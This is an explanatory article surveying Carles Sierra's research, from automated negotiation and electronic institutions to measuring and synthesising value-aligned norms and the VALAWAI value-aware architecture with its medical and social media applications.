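# Carles Sierra on value-aware AI and value-aligned norms in multi-agent systems

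## Negotiating agents, electronic institutions and agreement technologies, to 2018

Carles Sierra is a computer scientist who studies how autonomous programs can interact with one another, and with people, under shared rules. He received his doctorate in Barcelona in 1989 and has spent most of his career at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), near Barcelona. He has directed the institute since 2019, according to Fundació Bofill's *Carles Sierra*. In March 2019 he won the Autonomous Agents Research Award from the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM/SIGAI). Das (2019), in *2019 SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award Announcement*, credited him with seminal work on negotiation and argumentation, computational trust and reputation, and artificial social systems.

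Sierra's more recent research concerns value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people care about. He and his colleagues pursue alignment mainly through the rules that govern a whole society of agents, an approach that makes more sense given the two decades of earlier work on bargaining and rule-making.

In this field, an agent is a program, robot or person that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. In a multi-agent system, several agents with their own goals act and affect one another. A norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids an action, or changes its consequences, as a fine does. The norms in force together form the normative system.

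In *Machines that now what matters*, Sierra (2025) illustrates norms in a multi-agent system with irrigation in the Horta, the farmland around Valencia. In May 1435, 84 irrigators there approved formal regulations for sharing water. Each farm on a canal receives water in a fixed rotation. Farmers decide how much to take, but a farmer who fails to open the headgate when the water arrives must wait for the next turn. The farmers are agents, the canal and everyone on it form a multi-agent system, and the rotation is a norm. Monitoring is easy because the next farmer in line wants the water, and Sierra puts the frequency of sanctions at only 0.8%.

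Farmers who share a canal know each other and settle disputes at weekly meetings. Programs that belong to different owners have neither advantage, so they need a way to reach agreements with unfamiliar programs, and rules that hold even when those programs would otherwise ignore them.

### Automated negotiation

Sierra worked on the bargaining problem during a year at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, in 1996 and 1997. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) resulted from this work and sets out a formal model of how one agent negotiates with another over the provision of a service.

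Their test case came from British Telecom (BT), where preparing a quote for a customer's network involved several departments. In the agent version, a customer service agent hires an outside agent to check the customer's credit, and the two negotiate over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. The customer service agent then bargains with a design agent, which may need a surveyor and a legal check.

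An agent in this model scores any proposed contract by adding up its scores for the separate issues, each multiplied by a weight:

V(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ)

Each V runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa had already shown that two parties with scoring functions of this kind can compute an optimal deal if both reveal their functions. Competing firms will not reveal theirs, and as Faratin and colleagues put it, "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function". In their model, each agent therefore looks for a deal that the other side will accept and that scores as high as possible on its own private function.

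The agents negotiate by alternating offers. On receiving an offer, an agent works out the counter-offer it would send next and compares the two. It accepts the incoming offer if that scores higher, and otherwise sends the counter-offer. Once its deadline has passed, it withdraws.

Faratin and colleagues defined three families of "tactics" for computing counter-offers. With time-dependent tactics, the agent concedes as the deadline approaches. With resource-dependent tactics, its offers depend on a resource, such as the number of rival suppliers still negotiating. With imitative tactics, it copies the opponent's concessions, in percentage or absolute terms. An agent can also blend tactics. If a seller's time-dependent tactic suggests 180 and its imitative tactic suggests 160, and the seller gives time three times the weight of imitation, it asks for 175. In the paper, a "strategy" is a way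 of changing those weights during the negotiation.

The time-dependent rule is the easiest to follow in detail. For a buyer, who prefers low prices, the offer at time t is:

offer(t) = min + α(t) × (max − min)

α(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t / t_max)^(1/β)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest prices the buyer will consider, and t_max is the deadline. The constant k sets how far into that range the first offer lies, and the exponent parameter β controls the timing of concessions. A buyer with β below 1 concedes late, which is called a Boulware tactic, while one with β above 1 concedes early and is called a Conceder.

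For example, a buyer might have a range of 100 to 200, ten rounds to reach a deal, and no initial concession (k = 0). At round five, half the time has gone. If β is 0.5, then α is 0.5 squared, or 0.25, and the buyer offers 125. If β is 2, then α is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and the buyer offers about 171.

| Round | Concedes late (β = 0.5) | Steady (β = 1) | Concedes early (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
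| 2 | 104 | 120 | 145 |
| 5 | 125 | 150 | 171 |
| 8 | 164 | 180 | 189 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If the seller asks for 160 and does not move, the early conceder accepts in round four, when its next offer would have been 163. The late conceder does not accept until round eight. It gets a better price if the seller comes down in the meantime, but it gets no deal if the seller's deadline falls in round six.

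Faratin and colleagues expected patient (Boulware) agents to do best when deadlines were long. They tested this by simulating one client and one server bargaining over price alone in 200 randomly generated environments, pitting nine groups of tactics against each other. Boulware agents got good prices when they closed a deal, but they closed far fewer deals than any other group. When failed negotiations counted as zero, agents that conceded at a roughly steady rate had the best average results. Boulware agents also exchanged the most messages, and once the experimenters charged a tax on each message, Conceders did better than they did.

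The Boulware agents in the main test were extremely rigid, though, and milder versions did better. The team also attributed part of the result to the mix of opponents. An early run favoured clients over servers, a bias the team traced partly to the imitative tactics and partly to the client always opening the bidding. Choosing the first bidder at random removed the second source of bias. The experiments therefore support only the modest conclusion that the best way to concede depends on the deadline, the cost of communication and who else is in the market. A later paper, *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Issue Trade-Offs in Automated Negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002), added a strategy for trading one issue against another, as when a buyer accepts a later delivery for a lower price.

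### Electronic institutions

The negotiation model assumes that offers alternate, messages arrive without delay, and an agent stands by its offer until it receives a counter-offer. Something has to ensure that these assumptions hold when the agents are programs from different owners.

Between 1995 and 2000, Sierra led FishMarket, a project that built an electronic auction house modelled on Spanish fish markets. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Sierra, 2022), it was the first broker-mediated auction in Europe, and researchers used it for academic competitions between 1997 and 2000. The general idea behind it is the electronic institution, a software environment that fixes the roles, permitted messages and rules under which agents interact. *Communicating open systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012), co-written by Sierra and his IIIA colleague Pablo Noriega, gave the first complete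 formal account of electronic institutions. In an open system, agents may come and go at any time, and nobody knows in advance who built them or how they work inside.

The designer starts with roles, such as buyer, seller and auctioneer in a fish market, and writes rules for them because the individual agents are still unknown. A new agent enters as a "guest" and states which roles it wants, and the institution checks its credentials. Each role has some public attributes, such as a buyer's credit balance, which the institution can read and change.

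Scenes come next, one for each activity: registering buyers, delivering fish, the auction, payment and collection. A scene is a map of the states a conversation can be in and the moves that lead from one state to the next. The designer can also set limits, such as a minimum of three bidders and a maximum of twenty. Transitions between scenes control who can go where and in what order.

Inside a scene, agents can only send messages. Each message has a type (such as informing or requesting), content, a time, and a sender and a receiver, each acting in a role. For example, a buyer might inform the auctioneer of a bid of 15 euros for cod. Every permitted message can have preconditions and postconditions. In an ordinary rising auction, the precondition might be that a new bid exceeds the last one by at least 5 euros. The postcondition describes what changes after the message is sent. A scene can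 also change when no one sends a message, as when five seconds without a bid move it to the point where the auctioneer may close the round.

Mediterranean fish markets use Dutch auctions. An administrator sets a starting price above the seller's reserve, and the auctioneer calls lower and lower prices until somebody bids. If only one buyer bids, that buyer can buy the fish. If several bid at the same price, nobody gets the fish and the auctioneer starts again from a higher price.

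The model by d'Inverno and colleagues builds obligations, such as the debt a buyer owes after winning a lot, into the institution's software rather than expressing them in a separate language. When a buyer wins, the software deducts the bid from the buyer's credit. Only buyers who have paid can move to the collection scene, so in practice an agent cannot default inside the institution.

Enforcement also works as a filter. The institution has no access to an agent's reasoning and no control over it, but it checks each attempted message and lets only admissible ones take effect. This is stricter than most human arrangements. A farmer in the Horta can open a headgate out of turn and risk a fine, whereas a bid out of turn in an electronic fish market does not count. But the institution governs only what passes through it, so the software cannot check whether two buyers have agreed by telephone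 to keep prices low.

The authors wrote the model in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software, and linked it to working tools. A designer describes the institution in a language called ISLANDER, and a component called AMELI supports the agents' interactions while the institution runs.

### Agreement technologies

By the mid-2000s, negotiation and electronic institutions looked like parts of one subject. "Agreement technologies" became the name for methods that let autonomous agents reach agreements and keep them. Sierra was principal investigator of a Spanish national project of that name, which ran from October 2007 to December 2013. Sascha Ossowski of the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid chaired a parallel European network from 2008 to 2012 under COST, a scheme that coordinates nationally funded research. Ossowski (2013) reported in *Agreement Technologies* that the network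 linked 25 countries on a budget of 433,281 euros, most of which went on meetings and research visits. The network also produced a 37-chapter book.

The network divided the field into five strands. Semantics deals with whether two agents mean the same thing by the same word. Norms limit what agents may agree to, and organisations structure the process. Negotiation and argumentation produce the agreement itself. Trust uses the record of past agreements to help an agent decide whom to deal with again. The strands can partly replace one another. Ossowski noted that the more norms a system can enforce, the less its members need to rely on trust, although enforcement has its own drawbacks.

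*Agreement Computing* (Sierra, Botti and Ossowski, 2011) is the programme's most ambitious statement. Programmers normally specify in advance how two pieces of software will work together, but they cannot do this when the components come from strangers and keep changing. The paper proposes that the components reach an agreement themselves, while running, and then carry it out. An agreement might cover the meaning of the data, the protocol to follow and the constraints on each side's behaviour. The system would then check every interaction against the agreement, much as a programming language checks that a procedure expecting a number is not given text.

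The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. Sierra and colleagues wrote that cryptography can largely establish who an agent is, but that no definitive method could guarantee how a remote service would behave, and that a self-interested agent might break an agreement whenever it stood to gain. They also made the choice of norms "a matter of agreement between the entities", so that agents would settle the rules of an interaction as well as its terms.

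Applications came more slowly. The Spanish project's products included mWater, a demonstrator that simulates a market in water rights (Universitat Politècnica de València, *Recent submissions*). In March 2012 the Spanish trade publication Casadomo (2012) reported that systems for electronic negotiation and reputation might start to take hold within two to five years. Sierra estimated that applications for collective purchasing and virtual communities were about ten years away.

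### Rules without a stated purpose

All of this work treats rules as a means of coordination. An electronic institution can make sure that every bid is valid and every winner pays, but that does not make the market a good one. D'Inverno and colleagues deliberately exclude from their model how well an institution performs against collective or individual goals, and they describe the institution as indifferent to what its participants want.

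In a fish auction, every transaction could satisfy its preconditions even if the three richest buyers took the whole catch every morning, or if prices fell so low that the smaller boats stopped going out. A designer who cared about the small boats would have to notice the problem from outside and rewrite the rules by hand. The designer could not state "fair shares" inside the model or measure whether the new rules came any closer to achieving them. Letting the agents choose the norms does not help much either, because they can agree on rules that suit them and hurt everyone else.

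In January 2018 Sierra's IIIA colleague Nardine Osman began leading a three-year national project on this problem, "Imbuing values in the coordination of hybrid social networks".

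## Defining and designing norms that serve a value, 2019 to 2023

In *Value alignment* (2021), first presented in 2019, Sierra, Osman and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether a norm serves a value such as fair distribution. They define a value as a preference between states of the world, and a norm as aligned with that value if it tends to move the world towards preferred states.

The proposal rests on four assumptions. First, values are part of how an agent thinks. The paper follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating them as standards that refer to desirable goals and apply across many situations. Second, the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of acting on it, which makes the approach consequentialist. Third, norms exist to encourage some behaviours and discourage others. Fourth, agents act in a regulated online system, much like an electronic institution, where they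 all share one state of the world.

### Scoring a norm

The model of the world consists of states, actions, and the transitions that actions cause between states. Being paid moves an untaxed worker from a state with x euros to one with x plus the salary. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same action leads to a different state, with x plus 80% of the salary.

This model represents an agent's value as a function, Prf(s, s′), which gives the degree to which the agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to that value, from −1 (much worse) through 0 (no difference) to 1 (much better). Someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay. Each agent has its own function, so two people who both value equality can score the same change differently.

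The degree of alignment of a norm is the average of these numbers along the paths that the world can take once the norm applies:

alignment = (sum of Prf over every transition in every path) / (total number of transitions)

The norm serves the value if the result is positive and works against it if the result is negative. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling x random paths of l steps each, adding up the preferences and dividing by x × l.

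This average gives every path equal weight, however unlikely the path is. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest weighting paths by their probabilities where these are known. The simplification matters most for safety, because a rule that leads to an accident once in a thousand trips can get the same score as a rule that leads to one every other trip. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, applied the formula to Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, and kept the equal weights. In their driving example, the norm "always drive slow" scores 0 for safety and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. They give the fast driver a 0.8 chance of ending up in an unsafe state, but the formula does not use that probability.

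The slow driver scores 0 because the formula measures average improvement, and a car that stays safe throughout never moves to a better state. A car that stayed wrecked throughout would also score 0.

When several agents or several values are involved, someone has to combine the scores, and the order of combination can decide the result. Suppose two agents judge a change by its effect on privacy and on security. One gives it 0.8 for privacy and −0.4 for security, and the other gives the reverse. Taking each agent's worst score and then averaging across agents gives −0.4, so the change is rejected. Averaging the agents' scores for each value first gives 0.2 for both privacy and security, so the worst score is 0.2 and the change is approved.

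Taking simple averages at both steps removes the conflict, since either order then gives 0.2. But an average also lets a large gain in security offset a loss of privacy. Sierra and colleagues accept that their consequentialism makes values commensurable, meaning measurable on a common scale, and they leave the choice of aggregation method open. Anyone who thinks that no gain in security can offset certain losses of privacy will object to the common scale itself, whatever the aggregation method.

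### A prisoner's dilemma with taxes

Sierra and colleagues tried the formula on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always gains more by defecting, but both gain more if both cooperate than if both defect. The players repeat the game and accumulate their gains. Sierra and colleagues compared no tax, an incremental tax (gains of 0 and 3 are untaxed, a gain of 6 is taxed 3, and a gain of 9 is taxed 5) and a flat tax of one third.

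| Choices | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the second player defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Only the first player defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The strictest reading of equality looks only at the gap between the players' totals, x and y:

inequality = |x − y| / max(x, y)

Prf = inequality before the round − inequality after it

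If both players have 12 and only the second defects, the totals without tax become 12 and 21, for a score of −9/21, or −0.43. The incremental tax gives 12 and 16, for a score of −0.25, and the flat tax gives 12 and 18, for −0.33. All three outcomes are less equal than the starting point, but inequality increases least under the incremental tax.

Over a whole path, the intermediate terms cancel because the inequality after one round is also the inequality before the next. This leaves the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end. Under this reading, nine rounds of extreme inequality followed by one of equality score the same as ten rounds of equality.

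The researchers sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds each. In some settings one player always cooperated or always defected while the other chose at random, and in one setting both chose at random. Under strict equality, the incremental tax ranked first whenever one player's behaviour was fixed, and no tax and the flat tax tied for second. All three norms tied when both players chose at random because, Sierra and colleagues explain, such play already leads to an equal society.

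A typical game shows why the flat tax does not help. Suppose both players start from zero (counting two zero totals as equal), the first always cooperates, and the second cooperates in five of ten rounds. Without tax, the totals end at 30 and 75, an inequality of 0.60. The flat tax takes the same proportion from both, leaving 20 and 50, so inequality stays at 0.60. The incremental tax leaves 15 and 35, which lowers it to 0.57, an advantage of only 0.003 per round. The paper prints rankings without the underlying scores, so the winner's margin is hard to judge.

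Weaker readings of equality mostly produced ties. One rewards equality only if the agent's own gain does not fall, and another rewards the agent's own gain only if equality does not fall. Under both, the incremental tax ranked first when the other player always defected, and otherwise no single norm ranked first. For an agent who cared only about personal gain, having no tax ranked first or tied for first in every setting.

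The winning tax also has a drawback that the strict equality score doesn't measure. Under this tax, two cooperators get 3 each, the same as two defectors, so mutual cooperation no longer has any benefit over mutual defection. A designer would need a second value, such as prosperity, to account for this loss.

### Searching for better norms

In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers wrote three taxes and compared them. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, started from the value instead and had a program search for norms that serve it. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, developed the method further. The designer describes the possible states of a society, writes norms with adjustable numbers in them, and writes a function that scores any state from −1 to 1 for each value. The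 program then looks for the numbers that give the highest alignment:

alignment of norms N with value v = expected score of the final state under N

Unlike the earlier model, this one considers only the final state for every value, not just for strict equality. It also takes the score from an outside evaluator, such as a tax authority, rather than from individual agents. Montes and Sierra call this second change the more significant. The new version also no longer needs paths to be equally likely. The program simulates the society many times, so common outcomes weigh more than rare ones, provided that the simulated agents behave like real ones.

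Scoring only outcomes leaves out values that concern how people reach a result, such as consent or keeping promises. A designer could record broken promises as part of the state or, as an alternative that Montes and Sierra mention, score every state along the way. Either way, the designer has to think of these values beforehand.

Their test society has 200 agents with random wealth between 0 and 100, divided into five equal groups from poorest to richest. Each round, the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten agents are evaders who always try to avoid paying. Four norms govern the society: each group's tax rate, each group's share of the fund, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half), and the fine.

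The two values are equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Fairness is 2 × the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group, minus 1. With no taxes, equality is 0.34. Fairness is −0.59, because about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest group by chance.

Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. It begins with 100 random sets of numbers for the norms and simulates 500 runs of ten rounds under each. It then uses small tournaments to select sets with better scores, blends those into new sets, and carries the five best sets over unchanged. The search can stop once a set scores above 0.9. The "optimal" norms are therefore very good, but not guaranteed to be the best possible.

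| Search target | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | Catch rate / fine (%) | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 / 61 | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 / 56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Both combined | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 / 77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
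| Highest minimum | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45 / 85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality tax everyone at broadly similar rates, so rich agents pay more in absolute terms, and then return the money fairly evenly. The norms for fairness work less directly. They tax the top groups heavily, because evaders who escape detection grow rich, and send the money to the middle, where most agents are honest. Almost no money flows into or out of the poorest group, and evaders who fall into it stay there.

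The poorest group always has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 law-abiding agents share that group and its 2% of the fund. The norms still score 0.93 for fairness because the fairness function counts only evaders. The program optimised the designers' definition of fairness, and a different definition would have led to different taxes. Montes and Sierra make the designer responsible for these definitions and hope that later work will automate the work of writing them. One later attempt to learn values from preferences is *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

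The simulated evaders also never stop evading. A fine can make them poorer but cannot deter them, though deterrence is a main purpose of fines in a real tax system. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason. They also warn that even a few norms can create a search space too large to explore.

### What each norm contributes, and which values conflict

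Montes and Sierra used the Shapley value to show a designer which of the twelve numbers returned by the search program matter. The Shapley value, which is unrelated to human values, is a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the team is the set of norms, and the winnings are the improvement in alignment over a baseline with no taxes, no detection, no fines and equal shares of the fund.

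The Shapley value of a norm is the average improvement in alignment from adding it, taken over every order in which the norms could be added. Suppose taxes alone raise alignment by 0.4, fines alone raise it by 0.1, and the two together raise it by 0.7. Taxes add 0.4 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.5. Fines add 0.1 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to the full 0.7.

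In the test society, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61 in equality. For fairness, the contributions are more widely spread, with 0.46 for detection, 0.45 for redistribution, 0.42 for fines and 0.19 for the tax rates. When the search combined both values, the tax rates' contribution was 0.00. This does not prove that they are useless, because a norm may help in some combinations and hurt in others, and the contributions can cancel out. Montes and Sierra checked for this and found that the equality system is the only one in which adding a norm never lowers the alignment.

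They also measured how compatible two values are under the same norms. Two values are compatible to degree d if the norms' alignment with each is at least d. The norms for equality are bad for fairness (alignment −0.28) because they let some evaders become the richest agents in the society. The norms for fairness are reasonably good for equality (0.60), partly because they push many honest agents into the lower half of the wealth range.

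A search for the highest compatibility produced scores of 0.74 for both equality and fairness. The combined search, which multiplies the two scores, produced 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness. Equality is 0.03 lower than in the first search and fairness is 0.14 higher, and a designer could defend either choice. The order of aggregation also matters. The compatibility search averages each value's score over all the runs, then takes the lower average. Montes and Sierra note that taking the lower score within each run first would be a different problem.

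### Judging actions, and several values at once

Norms can also be chosen without simulating their outcomes. Montes and Sierra contrast their method with that of Marc Serramià and colleagues, who start from a judgement of how far each candidate norm supports each value and then select the best set of norms. A later version of this approach bases that judgement on two scores for each action under each value, one for doing the action and one for not doing it. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between the two scores, and a prohibition by the same amount with the opposite sign.

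For example, cleaning up litter might score 0.8 for civility, while leaving it there scores 0. For punctuality, cleaning might score −0.5 and not cleaning 0.5. An obligation to clean then gets 0.4 for civility and −0.5 for punctuality. If civility counts double, the total is 0.3, so the obligation is worth having. A solver picks the set of norms with the highest combined total in which no norms contradict or duplicate each other.

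This approach can treat a lie as wrong even when it does no visible harm, which is hard to do in a model that scores only outcomes. But it has no simulation to reveal side effects, such as a tax meant to increase equality enriching the people who evade it. The scores can come from real people. Using answers from the 2017 European Values Study, the method recommended permitting both adoption by homosexual couples and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania. Norms aligned in this sense follow prevailing opinion, even when it would restrict a minority.

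Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, return to the tax society but let different wealth groups hold different values. They treat each value as a separate objective and use four evolutionary algorithms to find sets of norms that cannot be improved on one value without getting worse on another. The search therefore doesn't require deciding how much of one value to trade for another. The agents then vote on which set to adopt, but they weight the norms they prefer rather than the values those norms serve, so the final choice may depart from the values that guided the search. Riad and colleagues also criticise Montes and Sierra for aligning norms with a single value at a time, an objection that fits the 2021 paper better than the 2022 one, which combines two values.

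None of these experiments tests whether agents change their behaviour in response to a norm. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) address part of this gap in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, with methods for designing environments in which an agent learns to act on several moral values while pursuing its own objective.

Written rules seem to help today's language-model agents only modestly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of Claude agents build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They found that a written safety document raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 15 percentage points, putting one agent in charge of safety raised it by about 26, and doing both raised it by about 32.

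## Building value-aware systems: the VALAWAI project and its architecture, 2022 to 2026

In the tax experiments, Montes and Sierra chose the rules from outside, and the simulated taxpayers had no notion of equality or fairness. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Montes, Osman, Sierra and colleagues proposed that agents should judge norms for themselves.

A value-aware agent needs values in a form it can check. Montes and colleagues turn each value into a goal that depends on the context. At work, gender equality means equal pay and promotion for equal work, while at home it means an even split of the chores. An agent can meet a goal to different degrees, and each goal has a threshold for "good enough". The more an agent cares about economic equality, for example, the smaller the wealth gap it tolerates.

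The agent then works out or simulates a norm's outcome and checks how far it meets the agent's goals. A group of such agents can vote or negotiate over which norms to adopt. The human designer gives them their values and the tools for comparing norms, but doesn't write the norms. An agent might decide to break a norm, which the electronic fish market's software would not have allowed. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and it leaves open whose values the agents should get.

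In *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) propose representing values in a branching diagram, with abstract labels such as "fairness" at the top and properties that software can check at the bottom. Each entry also has a measure of importance. In a community whose members help each other, fairness might mean that nobody asks for help more than 125% as often as they have given it. A member who has helped eight times may ask ten times. A newcomer who has not yet helped anyone breaks the rule with a first request, and so does someone too ill to help. Writing the property out lets people see and object to this problem, which the label "fairness" alone would hide.

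*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) sets out the wider programme. Osman defines value-aware AI as a system that identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. Value engineering is the research field that tries to build such systems. Following the definition, its roadmap is to learn and represent values, align agents and societies with them, and explain behaviour by reference to them. The search for value-aligned taxes is part of the work on alignment. Osman describes work on explanation as underdeveloped.

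### The project and its idea of awareness

VALAWAI is the main attempt to turn this roadmap into software. The European Innovation Council contributes 3,926,432 euros, and Sierra's institute coordinates the project through CSIC. According to VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements*, the institute works on the medical application with the research institute of Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. Ghent University and the Italian Institute of Technology work on social robots, Sony leads the work on social media, and Studio Stelluti publicises the results. In mid-2026 the European Innovation Council said the project was nearing its final phase and the partners were consolidating an open-source toolbox and validating the technology in real-world settings.

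The original objective, as given in CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions* (CORDIS is the European Union's research database), was a component "performing the same function as human moral consciousness". Sierra now describes the goal in more modest terms. Sierra, in *Máquinas que saben lo que importa* ("Machines that know what matters"), a 2026 book chapter, claims only awareness, which he separates from any capacity for experience. A system is aware of something in a given context if it meets three conditions:

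- It has access to a computational representation of the thing.
- The representation is coherent and free of critical ambiguities.
- The system can express the representation in terms that people understand.

For example, a care robot would be aware of privacy if it stored what privacy means in a particular home, if that information did not both permit and forbid mentioning a diagnosis to a neighbour, and if it could explain why it had kept quiet.

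Sierra contrasts two ways of getting values into a system. In value-sensitive design, engineers identify the relevant values and build the product around them. He considers this useful but rigid, because the engineers have to redesign the product for a new setting. In value embedding, which he prefers, the system holds an internal representation of the values and uses it to adapt to new situations.

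The representation links values, norms and behaviour in a triangle, and the system can check each side: whether the behaviour serves the value, whether it obeys the norm, and whether the norm and the value rank possible worlds in the same order. Suppose a designer measures gender equality by the average pay gap and adopts the norm "equal pay for equal work". A firm could obey the norm in every job and still have a large gap because it hires women mostly for the worst-paid jobs. The designer could then see that the behaviour obeys the norm but doesn't serve the value, so the norm is too weak.

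### Three levels and the connections between them

VALAWAI's architecture is the Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace (RGNW). It draws on a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Sierra and his colleagues added a layer for reflection.

The lowest level, C0, contains fast, reactive modules connected to the system's sensors and actuators. One C0 module might scan social media posts for hate speech as they appear. At C1, the deliberative level, modules combine information from C0 and choose actions. C2, the reflective level, holds the values in symbolic form and monitors the other two levels.

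C2 changes which of the modules below it can communicate, by activating, inhibiting or redirecting connections, without rewriting the modules themselves. A home robot, for instance, might have one C1 module that recalls past conversations and another that drafts replies. When a visitor comes in, C2 could cut the connection between the two. The second module would keep drafting replies, but without access to the owner's private stories. All modules run at the same time, so C2 can intervene during a conversation.

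Sierra compares C2 to a personal electronic institution. The values are its design goals, and the norms derived from them govern communication between modules.

The Sony team has studied how to measure whether information travels through such a system. Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, use conditional mutual information, a statistic that shows whether a module's output still depends on one input once the other inputs are known. If the drafting module's replies never vary with what C2 sends, no information is passing from C2 into the replies, even if the diagram connects the two modules. This tests the condition of access, but it can't show that the values in C2 are good or that C2 applies them correctly.

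### One patient, from C0 to C2

The medical application is a "value compass" that tells clinicians how far each possible action respects the four standard principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe a real case that helps show how it would work.

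Hospital del Mar assigns patients to one of five levels of treatment intensity, from no limits on treatment (level 1) to comfort care at the end of life (level 5). The patient in Case #4 was 73 and very frail, with complex chronic disease, no social support and a life expectancy of less than six months. The patient entered at level 4 (symptom control and palliative care). The doctor inserted a catheter into the abdomen to make the patient more comfortable, though the record lists the procedure as "not useful".

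The hospital's doctors analysed this case by hand. In Sierra's account of the clinical system, C0 would receive observations of the patient's age, frailty, pain and expected survival. The C1 modules would predict how the patient's condition might develop, work out which actions were feasible and pass the catheter on as one option. C2 would then compare that option with the four principles. The doctors judged that the catheter promoted autonomy and beneficence but demoted non-maleficence and justice. It also improved symptom control and quality of life but reduced cost efficiency.

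It is not clear what C2 should do next. Sierra writes that C2 changes the connections so that only actions consistent with the values reach the clinician. Applied strictly, that rule would keep the catheter off the screen even though the doctor had a good reason to choose it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe a tool that only reports which values each action promotes or demotes and leaves the decision to the doctor. Sierra also says the compass gives feedback on each option and does not replace the clinician. The advisory version seems much safer, because in a hard case almost every option conflicts with some principle. Surgery, for example, always does some harm. The four principles have no fixed priority, so C2 would have no basis for removing an option unless someone assigned them weights.

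C2 also needs a way to calculate these judgements. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, propose scoring beneficence and non-maleficence by the change in the patient's condition. In the simplest version, the score is

alignment = sum over relevant criteria of (value before − value after)

with each criterion coded so that lower numbers are better. If discomfort falls from 2 to 0 while frailty rises from 1 to 2, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the action promotes the value.

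Autonomy is measured differently, because misinforming a patient is wrong even if the patient recovers. It depends on three norms: inform the patient (unless the patient prefers not to know), respect the patient's wishes, and do not coerce or persuade. The medical team marks each norm as respected (1) or not (0), and a formula combines the marks. The researchers found no workable definition of justice. One difficulty is that judging justice requires comparing a patient's treatment with that of similar patients, but the data describe one patient at a time.

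Months of discussion with three doctors produced the relevant criteria, but these reflected only three people's views, so the team designed a larger study. Five professionals review 75 real cases for conflicts between values, and the researchers vary these cases to create about 150 synthetic ones. Ten doctors and nurses then each predict how patients in 15 cases would change after a given action. In a second round, each of them judges 45 other cases, so that every case gets three opinions on whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle. The researchers use a program to search for the arithmetic formula that best fits the answers, with a penalty for complexity.

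As printed, the search also lets a formula use the participant's own answer as an input, so a formula that repeated the answer would fit perfectly without explaining anything. This is probably a slip in the notation and easy to fix. The paper reports no results, so the compass is still a design with a few worked cases, and there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

### Moral values in posts, and a robot that talks

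The social media work uses much more data. In *Fine-Grained Clustering of Social Media*, Brugnoli, Gravino and colleagues studied the Italian debate about immigration on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They collected 175,938 tweets from 516 accounts (479 news outlets and 37 political entities) and 1,684,252 retweets of those tweets. They used a language model fine-tuned on Italian tweets to label each tweet with one of five moral pairs, such as care/harm or loyalty/betrayal, or with none.

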